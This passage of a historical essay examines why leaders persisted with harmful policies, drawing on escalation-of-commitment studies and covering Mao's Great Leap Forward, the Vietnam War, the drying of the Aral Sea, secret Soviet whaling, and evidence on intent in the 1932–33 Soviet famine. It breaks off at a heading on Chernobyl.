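Later experiments have had mixed results. *Individual Differences and the Escalation of Commitment Paradigm* (Singer and Singer, 1986) repeated the condition in which Staw's students had escalated and found no escalation. *Psychological antecedents of escalation behavior* (1996) tested 257 undergraduates and found that responsibility contributed to escalation but was not necessary for it. *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (2021) found no escalation among 365 participants, who invested more in the more promising projects. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an online record of attempts to repeat Staw's study, lists the 2021 failure and a mixed result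 from 2022. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), which was preregistered, found partial support for escalation.

The evidence is better for the sunk-cost effect, a closely related tendency to continue something because one has already spent money on it. A meta-analysis of 98 estimates found clear evidence of the effect, though its size depended on the kind of decision. So escalation is probably real, but weaker and less reliable than Staw's original result suggests.

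Schultze, Pfeiffer and Schulz-Hardt (2012), in *Biased Information Processing in the Escalation Paradigm*, tested how being responsible for a failed choice might lead people to put more money into it. In their first experiment, before reinvesting, some participants could ask for one of four expert opinions, two of which supported the original choice. Those responsible for a failure asked for a supportive opinion 39 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent in the other groups, so they were not avoiding criticism. But in later experiments, people responsible for a failure rated the evidence for reinvesting too favourably, which partly explained why they put in more money.

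At Lushan, Mao said he had read his colleagues' reports and had learnt to "listen for one or two weeks and then counter-attack". A leader like this can read every report and still give too little weight to the ones with bad news.

### Pride, ideology or fear of losing power

Self-justification may explain what Mao did in 1959. Another possible explanation is that his ideology led him to see failure as the work of enemies, as Stalin had when crops failed. He may also have been protecting his authority, since admitting a mistake might have encouraged colleagues to replace him. In their simplest forms, these explanations predict different behaviour on three occasions.

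| Explanation | Reports of starvation, late 1958 | Peng's letter, July 1959 | Colleagues offer to take the blame, January 1962 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-justification | Press on | Press on | Accept the offer |
| Failure seen as sabotage | Hunt for enemies | Hunt for enemies | Blame enemies |
| Defence of authority | Can afford to ease off | Punish the critic | Can afford to admit some fault |
| What Mao did | Eased off | Purged Peng and pressed on | Told colleagues to mention his faults |

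*Did Peng Zhen Rebel Against Mao?* (Torigian, 2026), a review of a new biography of a senior party official, describes the 1962 episode. Before a conference of more than 7,000 officials on the failure of the Leap, Deng Xiaoping and Peng Zhen (no relation to Peng Dehuai) wrote a statement that took full responsibility and called Mao's leadership correct. Mao was unhappy with it. He replied that "there are no saints" and told them not to be afraid to discuss his deficiencies. Torigian argues that Peng Zhen was doing what Mao wanted when he criticized Mao at the conference, although historians long treated the criticism as a revolt.

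The record best fits the explanation that Mao was defending his authority. He was as responsible for the Leap in late 1958 as in July 1959, and the news was bad both times. The main difference was that in July Peng Dehuai, who ran the army, had criticised him. Mao also reversed the sparrow campaign easily, after a report that accused nobody. At the 1962 conference Liu Shaoqi conceded that many of the points in Peng's letter were true, but the party still held Peng guilty of conspiracy.

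The sabotage explanation fits 1959 less well. At Lushan, Mao attributed the failures mainly to haste, inexperience and planners who had stopped planning. He blamed class enemies after the Xinyang report, but by then he was changing course. Blaming them may have made the retreat easier, because he could stop the killing without admitting that his own policy had caused it.

Mao's defence of his authority explains why he purged Peng, but doesn't fully explain why he also revived the Leap. He could have dismissed Peng and kept easing conditions for the peasants. One reason he didn't may be that easing them would have made Peng look right. Another, which Bernstein emphasises, is that Mao still wanted what the Leap promised. Self-justification may have strengthened that desire, but it is hard to separate from sincere enthusiasm, as in Staw's experiment. Mao's defence of his authority may not have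 been calculated, either. He had taken three doses of sleeping pills and threatened to raise a new army, and may simply have been angry and frightened.

Mao may have been right to fear that admitting mistakes could cost him power. He admitted serious mistakes in 1959 and again in 1962 and stayed in power, but he made the first admission while threatening his critics, and he controlled the setting of the second. Khrushchev had less control over his colleagues, and they used his failures in agriculture against him when they removed him in 1964.

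Ordinary people also seem to reward persistence. In experiments by Umphres (2020), 2,754 American adults rated decision-makers who kept investing after an earlier investment as more competent, warm and confident than those who stopped. Without an earlier investment, the ratings were reversed. The survey covered only small decisions, but the results suggest that a leader could have a selfish reason to persist with a policy even without believing that it works.

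### Elected leaders and the war in Vietnam

Elected leaders escalate too, as we would expect if voters also admire persistence. In July 1965 George Ball, a senior American diplomat, warned President Lyndon Johnson that once the United States had suffered heavy casualties in Vietnam, it could not stop short of its objectives without national humiliation. Johnson sent more troops anyway, and the number in Vietnam rose from about 184,000 at the end of that year to more than 500,000 in 1968.

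Johnson could not silence the critics he overruled. In 1966 a Senate committee led by a member of his own party held televised hearings on the war. In early 1968 a large communist offensive, which Americans watched on television, made official claims of progress hard to believe. That March Senator Eugene McCarthy, who was running against the war, won 42 percent of the vote in the New Hampshire primary to Johnson's 49 percent. By the end of the month, Johnson had restricted the bombing and announced that he would not seek re-election.

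Staw's experiment suggests that a new leader should find it easier to stop, because he did not make the original decision. Dunegan, Barton and Duchon, in *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*, found conditional support for this idea in a real organisation. But Richard Nixon, who succeeded Johnson in 1969, withdrew American troops only gradually and sent them into Cambodia in 1970. More than a third of the roughly 58,000 American deaths came after he took office. The last combat troops left in March 1973, and that summer Congress prohibited further American fighting in Indochina.

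That was more than seven years after Ball's warning, whereas Mao retreated fifteen months after Peng's letter. Elections and a free press do not guarantee a quick correction. Voters and journalists also responded mainly to the hardships Americans bore, such as conscription and casualties. More than a million Vietnamese died in the war, and like China's peasants, they could not vote out the government whose policy was killing them.

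The American checks did make the correction harder to undo. Congress had put its prohibition into law, and Nixon could not dismiss Congress. In China the retreat depended on Mao's continued approval, and later in 1962 he decided the colleagues repairing the damage had gone too far.

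## Soviet output targets, the Aral Sea and whaling

Mao revived the Great Leap Forward by punishing the defence minister who criticised it. Soviet leaders had no comparable fight while their planners drained most of the Aral Sea and their whalers wiped out whole populations of whales. Moscow judged the officials in charge by tonnes of cotton or whale. Most of the people who noticed the damage were fishermen and scientists, whom those officials could ignore.

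Tonnes of cotton were a proxy target, a measurable number that officials pursue in place of the thing it should represent. *The Truth About Soviet Whaling*, Berzin's memoir of his years as a biologist with the whaling fleets, gives another example. Soviet plans for metal goods included an estimate of the shavings that production would leave. The estimate became a target, so some factories made shavings on purpose.

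A proxy target does more damage when it harms outsiders than when it only wastes metal. Suppose a ministry can build four canals, each of which would add cotton worth 10 million roubles a year. The first would cost people downstream 2 million a year, and the next three would cost them 6, 14 and 30 million, because each canal leaves less water to spare. A government that counted both the cotton and the downstream losses would build two canals, for a net gain of 12 million a year. A ministry rewarded only for cotton would build all four, and the country would lose 12 million a year. If the people downstream could sue for their losses or vote the government out, the ministry would have a reason to stop at two.

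### Where the rivers went

The Aral Sea has no outlet. Its volume depends on how much water the Amu Darya and Syr Darya bring across the desert from the mountains:

change in volume = river inflow + rain and snow − evaporation

*Desiccation of the Aral Sea* (Micklin, 1988) gives the averages, which leave out a small inflow of groundwater.

| Cubic kilometres a year | 1926 to 1960 | 1960 to 1970 | 1970 to 1985 |
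|---|---|---|---|
| River inflow | 55.2 | 42.8 | 16.3 |
| Rain and snow | 8.2 | 8.4 | 6.6 |
| Evaporation | 64.1 | 63.3 | 56.2 |
| Change in volume | −0.7 | −12.2 | −33.3 |

An annual loss of 33.3 cubic kilometres of water, spread over the Aral Sea's average area of 53,660 square kilometres, lowers the surface by 62 centimetres a year. Between 1960 and the start of 1987, the level fell 12.9 metres and the sea lost two-thirds of its water.

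A lake loses less water to evaporation as it shrinks, so it can settle at a smaller size. With 16.3 cubic kilometres a year from the rivers, the Aral Sea would have stopped shrinking at about 18,000 square kilometres, roughly a quarter of its area in 1960. But the rivers brought only 5.2 cubic kilometres a year between 1981 and 1985, and almost nothing in 1986.

Farmers were irrigating 5 million hectares by 1960 with misleadingly little effect on the sea, because their canals mainly took water that would otherwise have evaporated in the rivers' marshy deltas. That spare water ran out in the 1960s, but the irrigated area kept growing, to about 7.6 million hectares in 1987. By 1986 the Karakum Canal alone was carrying more than 14 cubic kilometres a year into the desert. In the early 1980s only about 60 percent of the water taken for irrigation was of any use in the fields, the lowest share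 of any Soviet region.

The losses were clear by the mid-1960s, but planners kept adding land for cotton well into the 1980s, according to *Asia's Environments* (2021). Like the Chinese officials who invented record harvests, Uzbek officials reported cotton that nobody had grown, and Moscow paid for it.

### What the planners expected

Accounts differ on whether the planners foresaw that the sea would shrink. Multinational Monitor (1990) reported that they did not consider the effect on the sea, although several scientists had warned that it would shrink. Micklin found that the planners of the 1950s and 1960s did predict a much smaller sea, and that a number of experts thought the exchange worthwhile. Some even thought it desirable to reduce the Aral to a remnant of brine. National Geographic's *A Soviet sea, killed by an obsession with 'white gold'* also says that Soviet experts thought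 the sea worth sacrificing. Micklin's account is more convincing because he cites what Soviet specialists published at the time.

They argued that a cubic metre of water was worth far more in a field than in the sea. They were probably right about the things they counted. In 1957 fishermen caught 48,000 tonnes of fish in the sea, which received about 55 cubic kilometres of river water a year. That is less than one gram of fish per cubic metre of inflow. Around 1980 a hectare of irrigated land took about 18,500 cubic metres. If it yielded 2.5 tonnes of raw cotton, each cubic metre produced about 135 grams.

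The planners foresaw that the sea would shrink and chose to let it, but they were wrong about what a dry seabed would do. They expected fairly harmless calcium salts to settle first, and a hard crust of sodium chloride to hold down the more poisonous salts that followed. Some suggested farming the seabed. The crust did not form, and from 1975 satellites photographed huge storms of salt and dust. By the 1980s the wind carried off an estimated 43 million tonnes of salt a year, much of it towards the farmland of the Amu Darya delta.

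Planners had also dismissed the sea's influence on the climate. As the sea shrank, the growing season in the northern delta shortened by about ten days, and cotton plantations there had to switch to rice.

These were errors of prediction, and a few scientists had warned against them. But the larger error was to compare the value of cotton only with that of the few products of the sea that had a price. A Soviet study of the lower Amu Darya in 1983 put the annual damage at 92.6 million roubles, with fisheries making up 31 percent and harm to agriculture 42 percent. Living and working conditions accounted for only 6 percent, though people there were short of safe drinking water.

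Better forecasts did not change the policy either. In 1975, a commission concluded that irrigation at existing levels would eventually reduce the sea to a small, very salty reservoir. As EBSCO's *Supreme Soviet Declares the Aral Sea a Disaster Area* recounts, the commission forecast a level of 46.3 metres for 1990, assuming irrigation would become more efficient. The government did not make these improvements, and the level in 1990 was 38 metres.

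### Fish, illness and what remains of the sea

By the early 1980s, 20 of the Aral Sea's 24 native fish species had disappeared and the commercial catch was zero. Fishing had supported about 60,000 jobs in the 1950s. The canneries at Aralsk and Muynak, former ports now tens of kilometres from the water, stayed open by processing fish brought in from the Atlantic, Pacific and Arctic oceans.

The health effects are harder to measure. 17 Moments in Soviet History's *Desiccation of the Aral Sea* reports that 60 of every thousand babies in Karakalpakstan, the region around the Amu Darya delta, died in infancy in the late 1980s, the highest rate in the Soviet Union. Cancer and liver disease became more common there. The dust carried pesticide and fertiliser residues as well as salt, but people also drank polluted river water, worked in sprayed fields and were poor. Cotton growing contributed to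 most of these dangers, so it is easier to blame the cotton programme as a whole than to say how many people the dust made ill.

People who could make themselves heard in Moscow did better than the fishermen of Muynak, who had no well-known novelists to argue for them. In the 1970s the water ministry began designing a canal to bring 27 cubic kilometres of water a year from Siberian rivers to Central Asia. Russian writers and scientists attacked the scheme for the damage it would do in the north, and in August 1986 Mikhail Gorbachev's government stopped it. Gorbachev also thought it a poor investment, so the critics may not have been decisive.

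Once Gorbachev relaxed censorship, writers and journalists from around the Aral demanded help. A 1988 decree ordered cuts in cotton growing so that more water would reach the sea, according to ICE Case Studies. By then millions of people depended on irrigation, and in 1991 cotton made up a third of newly independent Uzbekistan's exports. In 1994 the Central Asian states promised 1 percent of their national income to a fund for the sea, but late that year the fund had still received no money.

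In 2005 Kazakhstan finished a dam that keeps the Syr Darya's water in the small northern basin. The water level rose, the water became less salty, and fish returned. In 2024 the northern basin held 21.4 cubic kilometres, about 2 percent of what the whole sea held in 1960. The Amu Darya no longer reaches the southern basin, which is now fed only by groundwater. Satellite images from August 2026 show a narrow strip of water in the west of the southern basin and desert where the rest used to be.

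### Counting whales by weight

The Soviet Union badly needed fat after the Second World War, but its fleets kept killing whales in later decades, when most whale products, unlike cotton, were in little demand. The country had signed the 1946 treaty under which the International Whaling Commission sets catch limits and protects the rarest species, but it secretly broke those rules for about thirty years from 1948.

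Ivashchenko and Clapham estimate in *Too Much Is Never Enough* that Soviet whalers killed 534,119 whales and did not report 178,726 of them.

| Whales | Reported | Killed |
|---|---|---|
| Humpback, Antarctic fleets | 2,710 | 48,721 |
| Southern right | 4 | 3,368 |
| Blue and pygmy blue, Antarctic fleets | 3,651 | 13,035 |
| Sperm, Antarctic fleets | 74,834 | 116,147 |
| Fin, Antarctic fleets | 52,931 | 44,960 |
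| North Pacific right | 11 | 681 |

The fleets reported more fin whales than they killed, probably because fin whales were legal and helped to make the totals believable.

Output targets explain much of the killing. *Soviet Illegal Whaling* (Ivashchenko, Clapham and Brownell, 2011) reports that crews earned a bonus of 25 percent for meeting their target and 60 percent for beating it by a fifth. Planners often based the next year's target on the last catch. In the 1961–62 season, the fleet of the factory ship Sovetskaya Rossiya had a target of 128,500 tonnes and produced about 141,900. Its next target was 138,150 tonnes. The fleet beat both targets by more than a tenth.

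Suppose a population of 25,000 whales grows by 8 percent a year, and a fleet has a target of 2,000 kills in the first year and 10 percent more each year after that. In the first year, population growth replaces the whales killed. After seven years, more than three-quarters of the original number remain. The fleet meets its target for twelve years, and its catch is largest in the twelfth. By then fewer than a thousand whales are left, and the fleet cannot meet even a fifth of the next year's target.

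The unit of measurement made things worse. The ministry assessed whaling together with fishing, by gross output, meaning the weight of whole animals caught. This is reasonable for fish, which weigh nearly as much after processing, but whalers often stripped off the blubber and threw the rest of the whale away. If a carcass had rotted on its way to the factory ship, the crew measured its length, looked up its weight in a table and counted that weight towards the plan, even if they then pushed the whale overboard intact.

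Each Soviet whaling fleet carried an inspector to enforce the international rules, but the inspector worked for the same ministry and received the same bonuses as the whalers. In 1968 the Dalniy Vostok fleet received two telegrams together, one with a complaint about the killing of undersized whales and the other with a request for 12,000 tonnes more than the plan. After stern warnings, the harpooners avoided whales that were illegal to kill and caught nothing for three days. Later that season they were again killing undersized whales and nursing mothers.

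### The records in the potato cellar

The Soviet government received accurate reports on its whaling. Scientists aboard the ships recorded the species, sex and length of the whales, and wrote secret reports at the end of each season. In the early 1960s, Berzin and his colleagues reported that the humpbacks south of Australia and New Zealand were almost wiped out. When another scientist warned the fisheries minister, Aleksandr Ishkov, that their grandchildren would live in a world without whales, Ishkov replied, "Your grandchildren aren't the ones who can remove me from my job." The exchange appears in Pacific Standard's *The Most Senseless Environmental Crime of the 20th Century*.

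The rules required scientists to destroy the original record of each whale, known as its passport, within months. Dmitri Tormosov, a biologist with the Yuriy Dolgorukiy fleet, had his colleagues keep theirs. He eventually stored more than 57,000 passports, covering 15 seasons, in his potato cellar.

In the early 1960s Sidney Holt, one of three scientists the Commission had asked to assess Antarctic whales, could not make sense of the Soviet figures, so the three ignored most of them. Norwegian whalers suspected that the Soviet Union voted for strict limits because only its competitors would obey them. Nobody formally accused the Soviet Union, partly for fear that it would leave the treaty. Norway proposed international observers in the 1950s, but the Soviet Union and Japan helped delay them until 1972, and then supplied the observers for each other's fleets.

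The false figures also led the Commission to make bad decisions. Soviet fleets in the North Pacific killed large numbers of small female sperm whales and reported them as males, so the Commission lowered the minimum legal length from 11.6 metres to 9.2 to protect the males. This encouraged whalers to take more females.

The secret began to come out in 1990, when the biologist Peter Best, who had found records of only 13 right whale foetuses, asked the Russian scientist Alexey Yablokov whether he knew of others. Yablokov had about 150, which implied that Soviet whalers had killed at least a thousand or two of these protected animals. In November 1993 Yablokov, as an adviser to President Boris Yeltsin, told a conference in Texas that the official catch records were false. Tormosov and other scientists then helped reconstruct the real ones.

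### Overuse in countries with a free press

Democracies also hunted whales recklessly, and legal whaling killed far more whales in the twentieth century than the secret Soviet hunt did. For much of the 1950s, the Netherlands denied that whales were in decline and resisted lower limits. But Holt and his colleagues had access to British and Norwegian catch records, and used them to show that the limits were much too high. By the 1965–66 season the Commission had cut the Antarctic limit by more than two-thirds. British and Dutch companies also had a financial reason to stop, and sold their fleets when whales became scarce, whereas Soviet fleets did not need to make a profit.

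Japan's free press did little to expose whaling fraud on the high seas, where there were no reporters. *Stretching the truth* (Clapham and Ivashchenko 2016) compared Soviet and Japanese records of female sperm whales killed in the Southern Hemisphere before 1972. In one Soviet fleet's true records, 2.8 percent of these whales were long enough to be legal. Japan reported 98.5 percent for its own catch, which is not credible. Evidence of Japanese falsification appeared in print only from the late 1990s, several years after Yablokov's speech.

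Canada overfished its cod despite public warnings. Newfoundland's inshore fishermen complained of shrinking catches in the 1980s, and in 1989 government scientists advised cutting the quota by about half. Ministers were worried about jobs and cut it much less. Many of the people a collapse would hurt could vote, but they also needed to fish that year. In July 1992 the government closed the fishery, which put about 30,000 people out of work.

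The closest comparison with the Aral is Owens Lake in California. Los Angeles began diverting the Owens River in 1913, and by 1926 the lake was practically dry. Its bed became one of the worst sources of dust in the United States, yet the city did not begin large-scale dust control until about 2000. Owens Valley residents had protested loudly from the start, and some dynamited the aqueduct, but Los Angeles voters far outnumbered them.

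In 1941 the city also began taking water from the streams that feed Mono Lake, farther north. By 1982 the lake had fallen about 14 metres, slightly more than the Aral fell between 1960 and 1987. A group of students surveyed its wildlife in 1976 and published their findings. Campaigners sued in 1979, and in 1983 the state's supreme court ruled that California had to weigh the harm to the lake when it allocated water. Regulators limited the diversions in 1994. Thirty years later Mono Lake had still not risen to its target level, but it was no longer shrinking towards a brine pool. It stopped shrinking because people who did not control the city's water department could force it to leave water in the streams.

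## Telling ignorance from indifference

Aleksandr Ishkov, the Soviet fisheries minister, had heard from his own scientists that the whales were disappearing, so a better count would not have saved them. Few officials explain themselves as frankly as he did, so for most of these disasters historians have to infer what a ruler knew and wanted from the ruler's actions.

One test is whether policy changed once the ruler learned the truth. If false beliefs caused the harm, accurate news should end it fairly quickly, whereas a ruler who had already accepted the harm has no reason to react. Orders can also show what the ruler knew. A ruler who believed a district had plenty of food would not post guards to stop starving people from leaving it. Secret orders are the best evidence, because the ruler did not write them to impress anyone.

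It also helps to ask whether the harm fell on people the ruler disliked, since an honest mistake about the harvest should hurt supporters and opponents alike. Punishing those who reported the harm suggests indifference, because a ruler who wanted the truth would have protected them.

Any of these signs can mislead. A callous ruler may send food because hunger has reached the capital, and the people a ruler dislikes may happen to live where the weather was worst. A ruler who jails a witness may know that the testimony is true, or may believe it is a lie.

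### Who died in the Soviet famine

Historians have argued for forty years about why so many of the dead in the famine of 1932 and 1933 were Ukrainian. Some, following Robert Conquest's 1986 book, hold that Stalin used hunger as a weapon against Ukraine. Others reply that Ukraine suffered most because it was a major grain region with bad weather, and that Soviet policy had no particular bias against Ukrainians.

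Markevich and colleagues tested both views with archive figures for 19 provinces in Russia, Ukraine and Belarus, which held 84 percent of the Soviet population. Officials had exaggerated the published harvest figures, so the researchers used a secret planning report that gave the share of each harvest the state had taken. They calculated the true harvest by dividing the state's grain collection by that share.

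| Ukraine | 1930 | 1931 | 1932 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest (million tonnes) | 23.2 | 16.8 | 9.1 |
| Taken by the state (million tonnes) | 7.7 | 7.3 | 4.2 |
| Share taken | 33% | 43% | 46% |

After the 1932 harvest, people in the Ukrainian countryside kept about 0.5 kilograms of grain per person per day, half as much as the year before. Soviet guidelines put their needs at 0.778 kilograms. If all the grain grown in Ukraine had stayed there, and townspeople and peasants had shared it equally, each person would have had 0.79 kilograms a day. The other republics would have had about 1 kilogram per person per day without any Ukrainian grain.

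That margin is very thin. The 0.79 kilograms includes seed for the next crop and doesn't account for losses in transport and storage, which one Soviet estimate put at about 5 percent. But the guidelines were for people doing physical work, and people can survive on less. In the famine of 1921 and 1922, the regions that starved had kept less than about 0.63 kilograms. Ukraine therefore grew enough in 1932 to prevent most of the deaths, though not enough for people to eat well and sow a full crop the next spring.

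The death rate in Ukraine rose from about 18 per thousand in ordinary years to about 60 in 1933. In Russia and Belarus it rose from 22 to about 30. Nobody recorded deaths by ethnic group, so Markevich and colleagues compared provinces, using an equation that in simplified form is:

extra deaths in 1933 = β × Ukrainian share of population + γ × grain harvested per person + other differences

If poor harvests decided who died, provinces with more grain should have lost fewer people. If policy was harsher on Ukrainians, death rates should have been higher where more of the population was Ukrainian. The researchers found no sign that better harvests lowered the death rate. But they estimated that, given the same weather and share of townspeople, an entirely Ukrainian province would have 51 more famine deaths per thousand people than a province with no Ukrainians.

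The same pattern appears in Russia and Belarus, where a quarter of the Ukrainians in the sample lived, and between districts of the same province. It does not appear in the famine of 1892, under the tsars, so long-standing Ukrainian customs probably do not explain it. Other minorities in the three republics died at about the same rate as Russians. However, the data leave out Kazakhstan, where Soviet policy did proportionately the most damage, according to Ellman's *The Role of Leadership Perceptions and of Intent in the Soviet Famine*.

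Grain collection was also biased against Ukrainians. If two provinces had equal harvests in 1932, the state would have taken a share 18 percentage points larger from a wholly Ukrainian province than from one with no Ukrainians. Planners had intended a similar bias since 1928, when they published targets for the next five years. Where two places had the same production target, the plan left each person in the Ukrainian one with 0.275 kilograms less grain a day, about a third of the official food requirement. The targets show discrimination but not a plan to kill, because they assumed much larger harvests, which would have left everybody enough to live on.

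To estimate what the bias cost, the researchers set β to zero and recalculated the deaths:

| Famine deaths predicted by the model (millions) | With the bias | Without it | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | 1.51 | 0.12 | 92% |
| Russia, Ukraine and Belarus | 2.26 | 0.51 | 77% |

If Ukrainians had died at the same rate as their neighbours, mostly Russians, the famine in Ukraine would have been a small fraction of its actual size. The exact percentages are much less certain than the direction of the result, because the model predicts far fewer deaths in Ukraine than the 2.6 to 3.9 million that demographers estimate, and it counts everything that went with being Ukrainian in those years as bias. When the researchers used the number of survivors in the 1939 census instead of death records, bias explained 50 percent of the missing people in Ukraine and only 14 percent across the three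 republics.

About half of the effect on deaths came through grain collection. The rest may have come from the seizure of other food, the closed borders or the lack of relief.

### Did Stalin want Ukrainians to starve?

Davies and Wheatcroft (2006), in *Stalin and the Soviet Famine of 1932-33*, argue that he did not. Between August 1932 and January 1933 the government cut the quota for Ukraine's peasant farms three times, from 5.83 million tonnes to 3.77 million. It reduced grain exports from 4.8 million tonnes to 1.8 million. From February to July 1933 the Politburo also made 35 top-secret decisions to send small amounts of food to the countryside, mainly to Ukraine and the North Caucasus. Townspeople were starving as well, and by that summer the urban death rate had at least doubled.

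Davies and Wheatcroft found no hint of a starvation policy in the leaders' most secret letters. Secret police reports even criticised local officials for taking the peasants' food. Davies and Wheatcroft ask who could have carried out such a policy if neither the police nor the party's leaders knew of it.

They still accuse Stalin of a "crime of omission", because he made no effort to get grain from abroad, partly to protect his claims that collective farming was succeeding. Lenin's government had openly admitted the famine of 1921 and accepted American aid, which saved many lives. By 2003 Conquest himself had written to Davies and Wheatcroft that Stalin did not inflict the famine on purpose, but that he could have prevented it and instead put other Soviet interests first.

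The secret relief decisions are good evidence both that the leadership knew people were dying and that, other things being equal, it preferred fewer deaths. The 1.8 million tonnes of grain it still exported would have fed more than six million people for a year at the official requirement of 0.778 kilograms per person a day.

The new data count more heavily against the claim that Ukrainians died in such numbers only because of where they lived, since equally productive provinces with few Ukrainians suffered less. The quota cuts do not undermine this evidence, because a government can lower everyone's quota and still take a larger share from one group.

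In *Counter-Reply to Naumenko on the Soviet Famine in Ukraine in 1933*, Tauger (2024) criticizes related work by one of the same researchers, arguing that harvest estimates based on weather miss plant diseases, such as the rust that infested fields across Ukraine. This criticism is reasonable, but Markevich and colleagues got similar results from the secret collection figures, which should reflect a diseased crop. Disease also cannot explain why the state took different shares of equal harvests.

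Ellman thinks Stalin may have intended some peasants to starve. In November 1932 Stalin called for a "knockout blow" against collective farmers who resisted, and in May 1933 he complained in a letter to the novelist Mikhail Sholokhov that grain growers were waging a "quiet" war on Soviet power. Stanislav Kosior, the party leader in Ukraine, reported in March 1933 that hunger had not yet taught many farmers good sense. Davies and Wheatcroft answer that Kosior's letter ended with an urgent request for grain, and that Stalin wrote to Sholokhov after the famine had peaked, when he needed someone to blame. Ellman concedes that the intended deaths may have been a very small proportion of the total.

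Statistics cannot settle this, because different motives would produce the same figures. Stalin may have wanted to punish Ukrainians, who had resisted collective farming more strongly than others. He may also have distrusted them so much that he took honest reports of a bad harvest for sabotage. In that case a false belief caused some of the deaths, but it concerned a people he already regarded as a threat. *The political economic causes of the Soviet Great Famine, 1932–33*, an earlier version of the study by Markevich and colleagues, concluded that the regime singled out Ukrainians to control grain production, not to exterminate them.

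The Soviet leadership knew about the famine in Ukraine by January 1933 at the latest, when it closed the borders to stop peasants from fleeing. It sent some relief, but far too little. It had also treated objections as treachery. Party committees in about fifty Ukrainian districts spoke out against the grain quotas in 1932, and in December the leadership issued a secret decree accusing Ukrainian nationalists inside the party of sabotaging grain collection. The failure lay in Moscow's objectives, because it knew about the deaths and accepted them. Historians still dispute whether it also wanted them.

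### What Mao knew

Dikötter's *Key Arguments*, a summary of his book on China's famine, reaches a similar verdict on Mao. He calls it "largely a myth" that the state took too much grain because it overestimated the harvest, and says this was at most partly true for the autumn of 1958. His most striking evidence is Mao's remark at a secret meeting in Shanghai on 25 March 1959 that it was better to let half the population die so that everyone else had enough to eat. O'Neill's *A calamity made by man* calls the remark "proof irrefutable" that Mao condoned mass starvation.

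Bernstein reads Mao's remark about letting half the people die as hyperbole. Mao talked just as casually about losing half the population in a nuclear war, and shortly after the Shanghai meeting he was worrying about people at risk of starvation. The historian Anthony Garnaut has argued that Mao meant halving the number of industrial projects so that the rest would have enough materials, and was not talking about peasants. In the sentence before the remark, Mao said that sharing resources evenly would ruin the Great Leap Forward, which fits Garnaut's reading.

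Bernstein thinks Mao's remark, though a figure of speech, may well have encouraged officials to collect grain until people died. Soon afterwards, a poster in Shandong claimed that Mao had given orders to let half the population starve.

At the same meeting, Mao suggested taking a third of the grain. How callous this was depends on the size of the harvest he had in mind. If it was the 375 million tonnes his vice-premier had guaranteed, he expected the peasants to keep 250 million tonnes, which was more than China's entire real harvest.

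On 25 April 1958 the party's central office in Beijing circulated a summary of telephone reports that described acute food shortages and starvation in 16 provinces and regions. The leaders therefore knew that hunger was widespread before the first harvest of the Leap, although the summary blamed local officials for failing to uncover it.

Much less news got through once the famine was at its worst. Local officials intercepted letters to Mao and punished the people who wrote them. In one Sichuan village, a man begged higher authorities to "save our lives". The local party secretary traced him, forged evidence against him and had him savagely beaten. By April 1960, 128 people in the man's brigade had died of hunger. Mao's doctor later doubted that Mao really knew what was happening, and Ó Gráda points out that China had no secret police on the Soviet scale to tell him. If Beijing's intentions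 were good, grain transfers also suggest that it did not know which provinces were starving, as Fan and colleagues inferred.

In *Agency and Famine in China's Sichuan Province, 1958–1962*, Bramall doubts that any explanation centred on Mao can account for where people died. Pi and Shuangliu are neighbouring counties on the same fertile plain, and in 1956 each had a death rate of 12 per thousand. In 1960 Pi's rate reached 175, while Shuangliu's never rose above 37 during the famine. Bramall concludes that the difference came from whether local officials obeyed Beijing's demands or evaded them. But Bramall also says that Mao's visit to Pi in March 1958 helped to radicalise its officials. Mao could therefore cause deaths in a county through his zeal without knowing how many people had died there.

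The deaths in China do not show the ethnic pattern found in the Soviet Union. Among Sichuan's Tibetans, who had little reason to like the government, the official death rate peaked at 18 per thousand, compared with 54 for the province as a whole. This is weak evidence of goodwill, since many Tibetans lived in remote mountains where the state collected little grain. The famine also struck the countryside that had brought the party to power, including the home provinces of its leaders. Townspeople did much better than peasants because the state fed the cities first. In Sichuan in 1960, the rural death rate was more than twice the urban one.

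Dikötter is right that Mao accepted some deaths and put other goals ahead of the peasants. Dikötter's stronger claim, that the party generally knew it was starving its own people, is truer of many county officials than of Mao. Mao's retreat after the Xinyang report suggests that he learned something new from it, though he had caused much of his own ignorance.

### Ignorance that suits the ruler

Mao's ignorance after Lushan was wilful, which puts it between simple ignorance and indifference. His false beliefs caused the harm, but he held them because of what he wanted.

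Suppose an accurate report would let a ruler save a starving province, and he values that at 3. The report would also prove a critic right, and he would lose authority that he values at 5. He is better off without the report, so he frightens the people who might write it, though he might well act on it if it reached him. If he cared three times as much about the province, saving it would be worth 9 to him, more than the authority he would lose, and he would send for the report.

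A ruler who learns of the harm he has caused may also hide it again. *The Mass Line on a Massive Famine* (Garnaut, 2014) describes the view that prevailed at the Chinese Communist Party conference of January 1962, after the leaders had seen the results of their own investigations. The view was that natural disasters had caused some deaths in isolated districts and that local counter-revolutionaries had made matters worse. The government did not release the death rates until the early 1980s.

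The table sorts the disasters that unchecked governments caused.

| Disaster | Main kind of failure | Deciding evidence | How settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet famine, especially in Ukraine | Objective failure | Moscow closed the borders and kept exporting grain | Intent to kill disputed |
| Lysenko's hold on biology | Wilful ignorance | The state jailed or dismissed scientists who could have tested his claims | Fairly clear |
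| Virgin Lands | Information failure and wilful ignorance | Khrushchev removed doubters, but bought grain abroad when the harvest failed | Mixed |
| Sparrow campaign | Information failure | Mao ended it after a cautious scientific report | Fairly clear, though biologists had warned him |
| Close planting and deep ploughing | Information failure | Officials faked the fields they showed to leaders | Mixed, since many farmers knew better |
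| China's famine until mid-1959 | Information failure | Beijing cut sowing because it expected a surplus | Disputed by Dikötter |
| China's famine from mid-1959 to October 1960 | Wilful ignorance | Mao purged critics, then retreated after the Xinyang report | Disputed |
| Drying of the Aral Sea | Objective failure | Planners expected the sea to shrink | Mixed, since they misjudged the salt and dust |
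| Soviet whaling | Objective failure | The ministry had accurate secret reports | Clear |
| Chernobyl | Information failure and wilful ignorance | Officials kept known reactor defects secret | Mixed |

Better information alone corrects only the errors that come from ignorance. A satellite that accurately measured every harvest would have shown the Chinese government in early 1959 that there was no surplus, and the government would probably have sown more grain and collected less. In January 1933, such a satellite would have shown a famine that Soviet leaders already knew about. At most, it might have convinced Stalin that the peasants were not hiding much grain. In China after Lushan, the satellite would have helped only if Mao could not punish the people who read the pictures.

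## Secrecy about known reactor defects before Chernobyl

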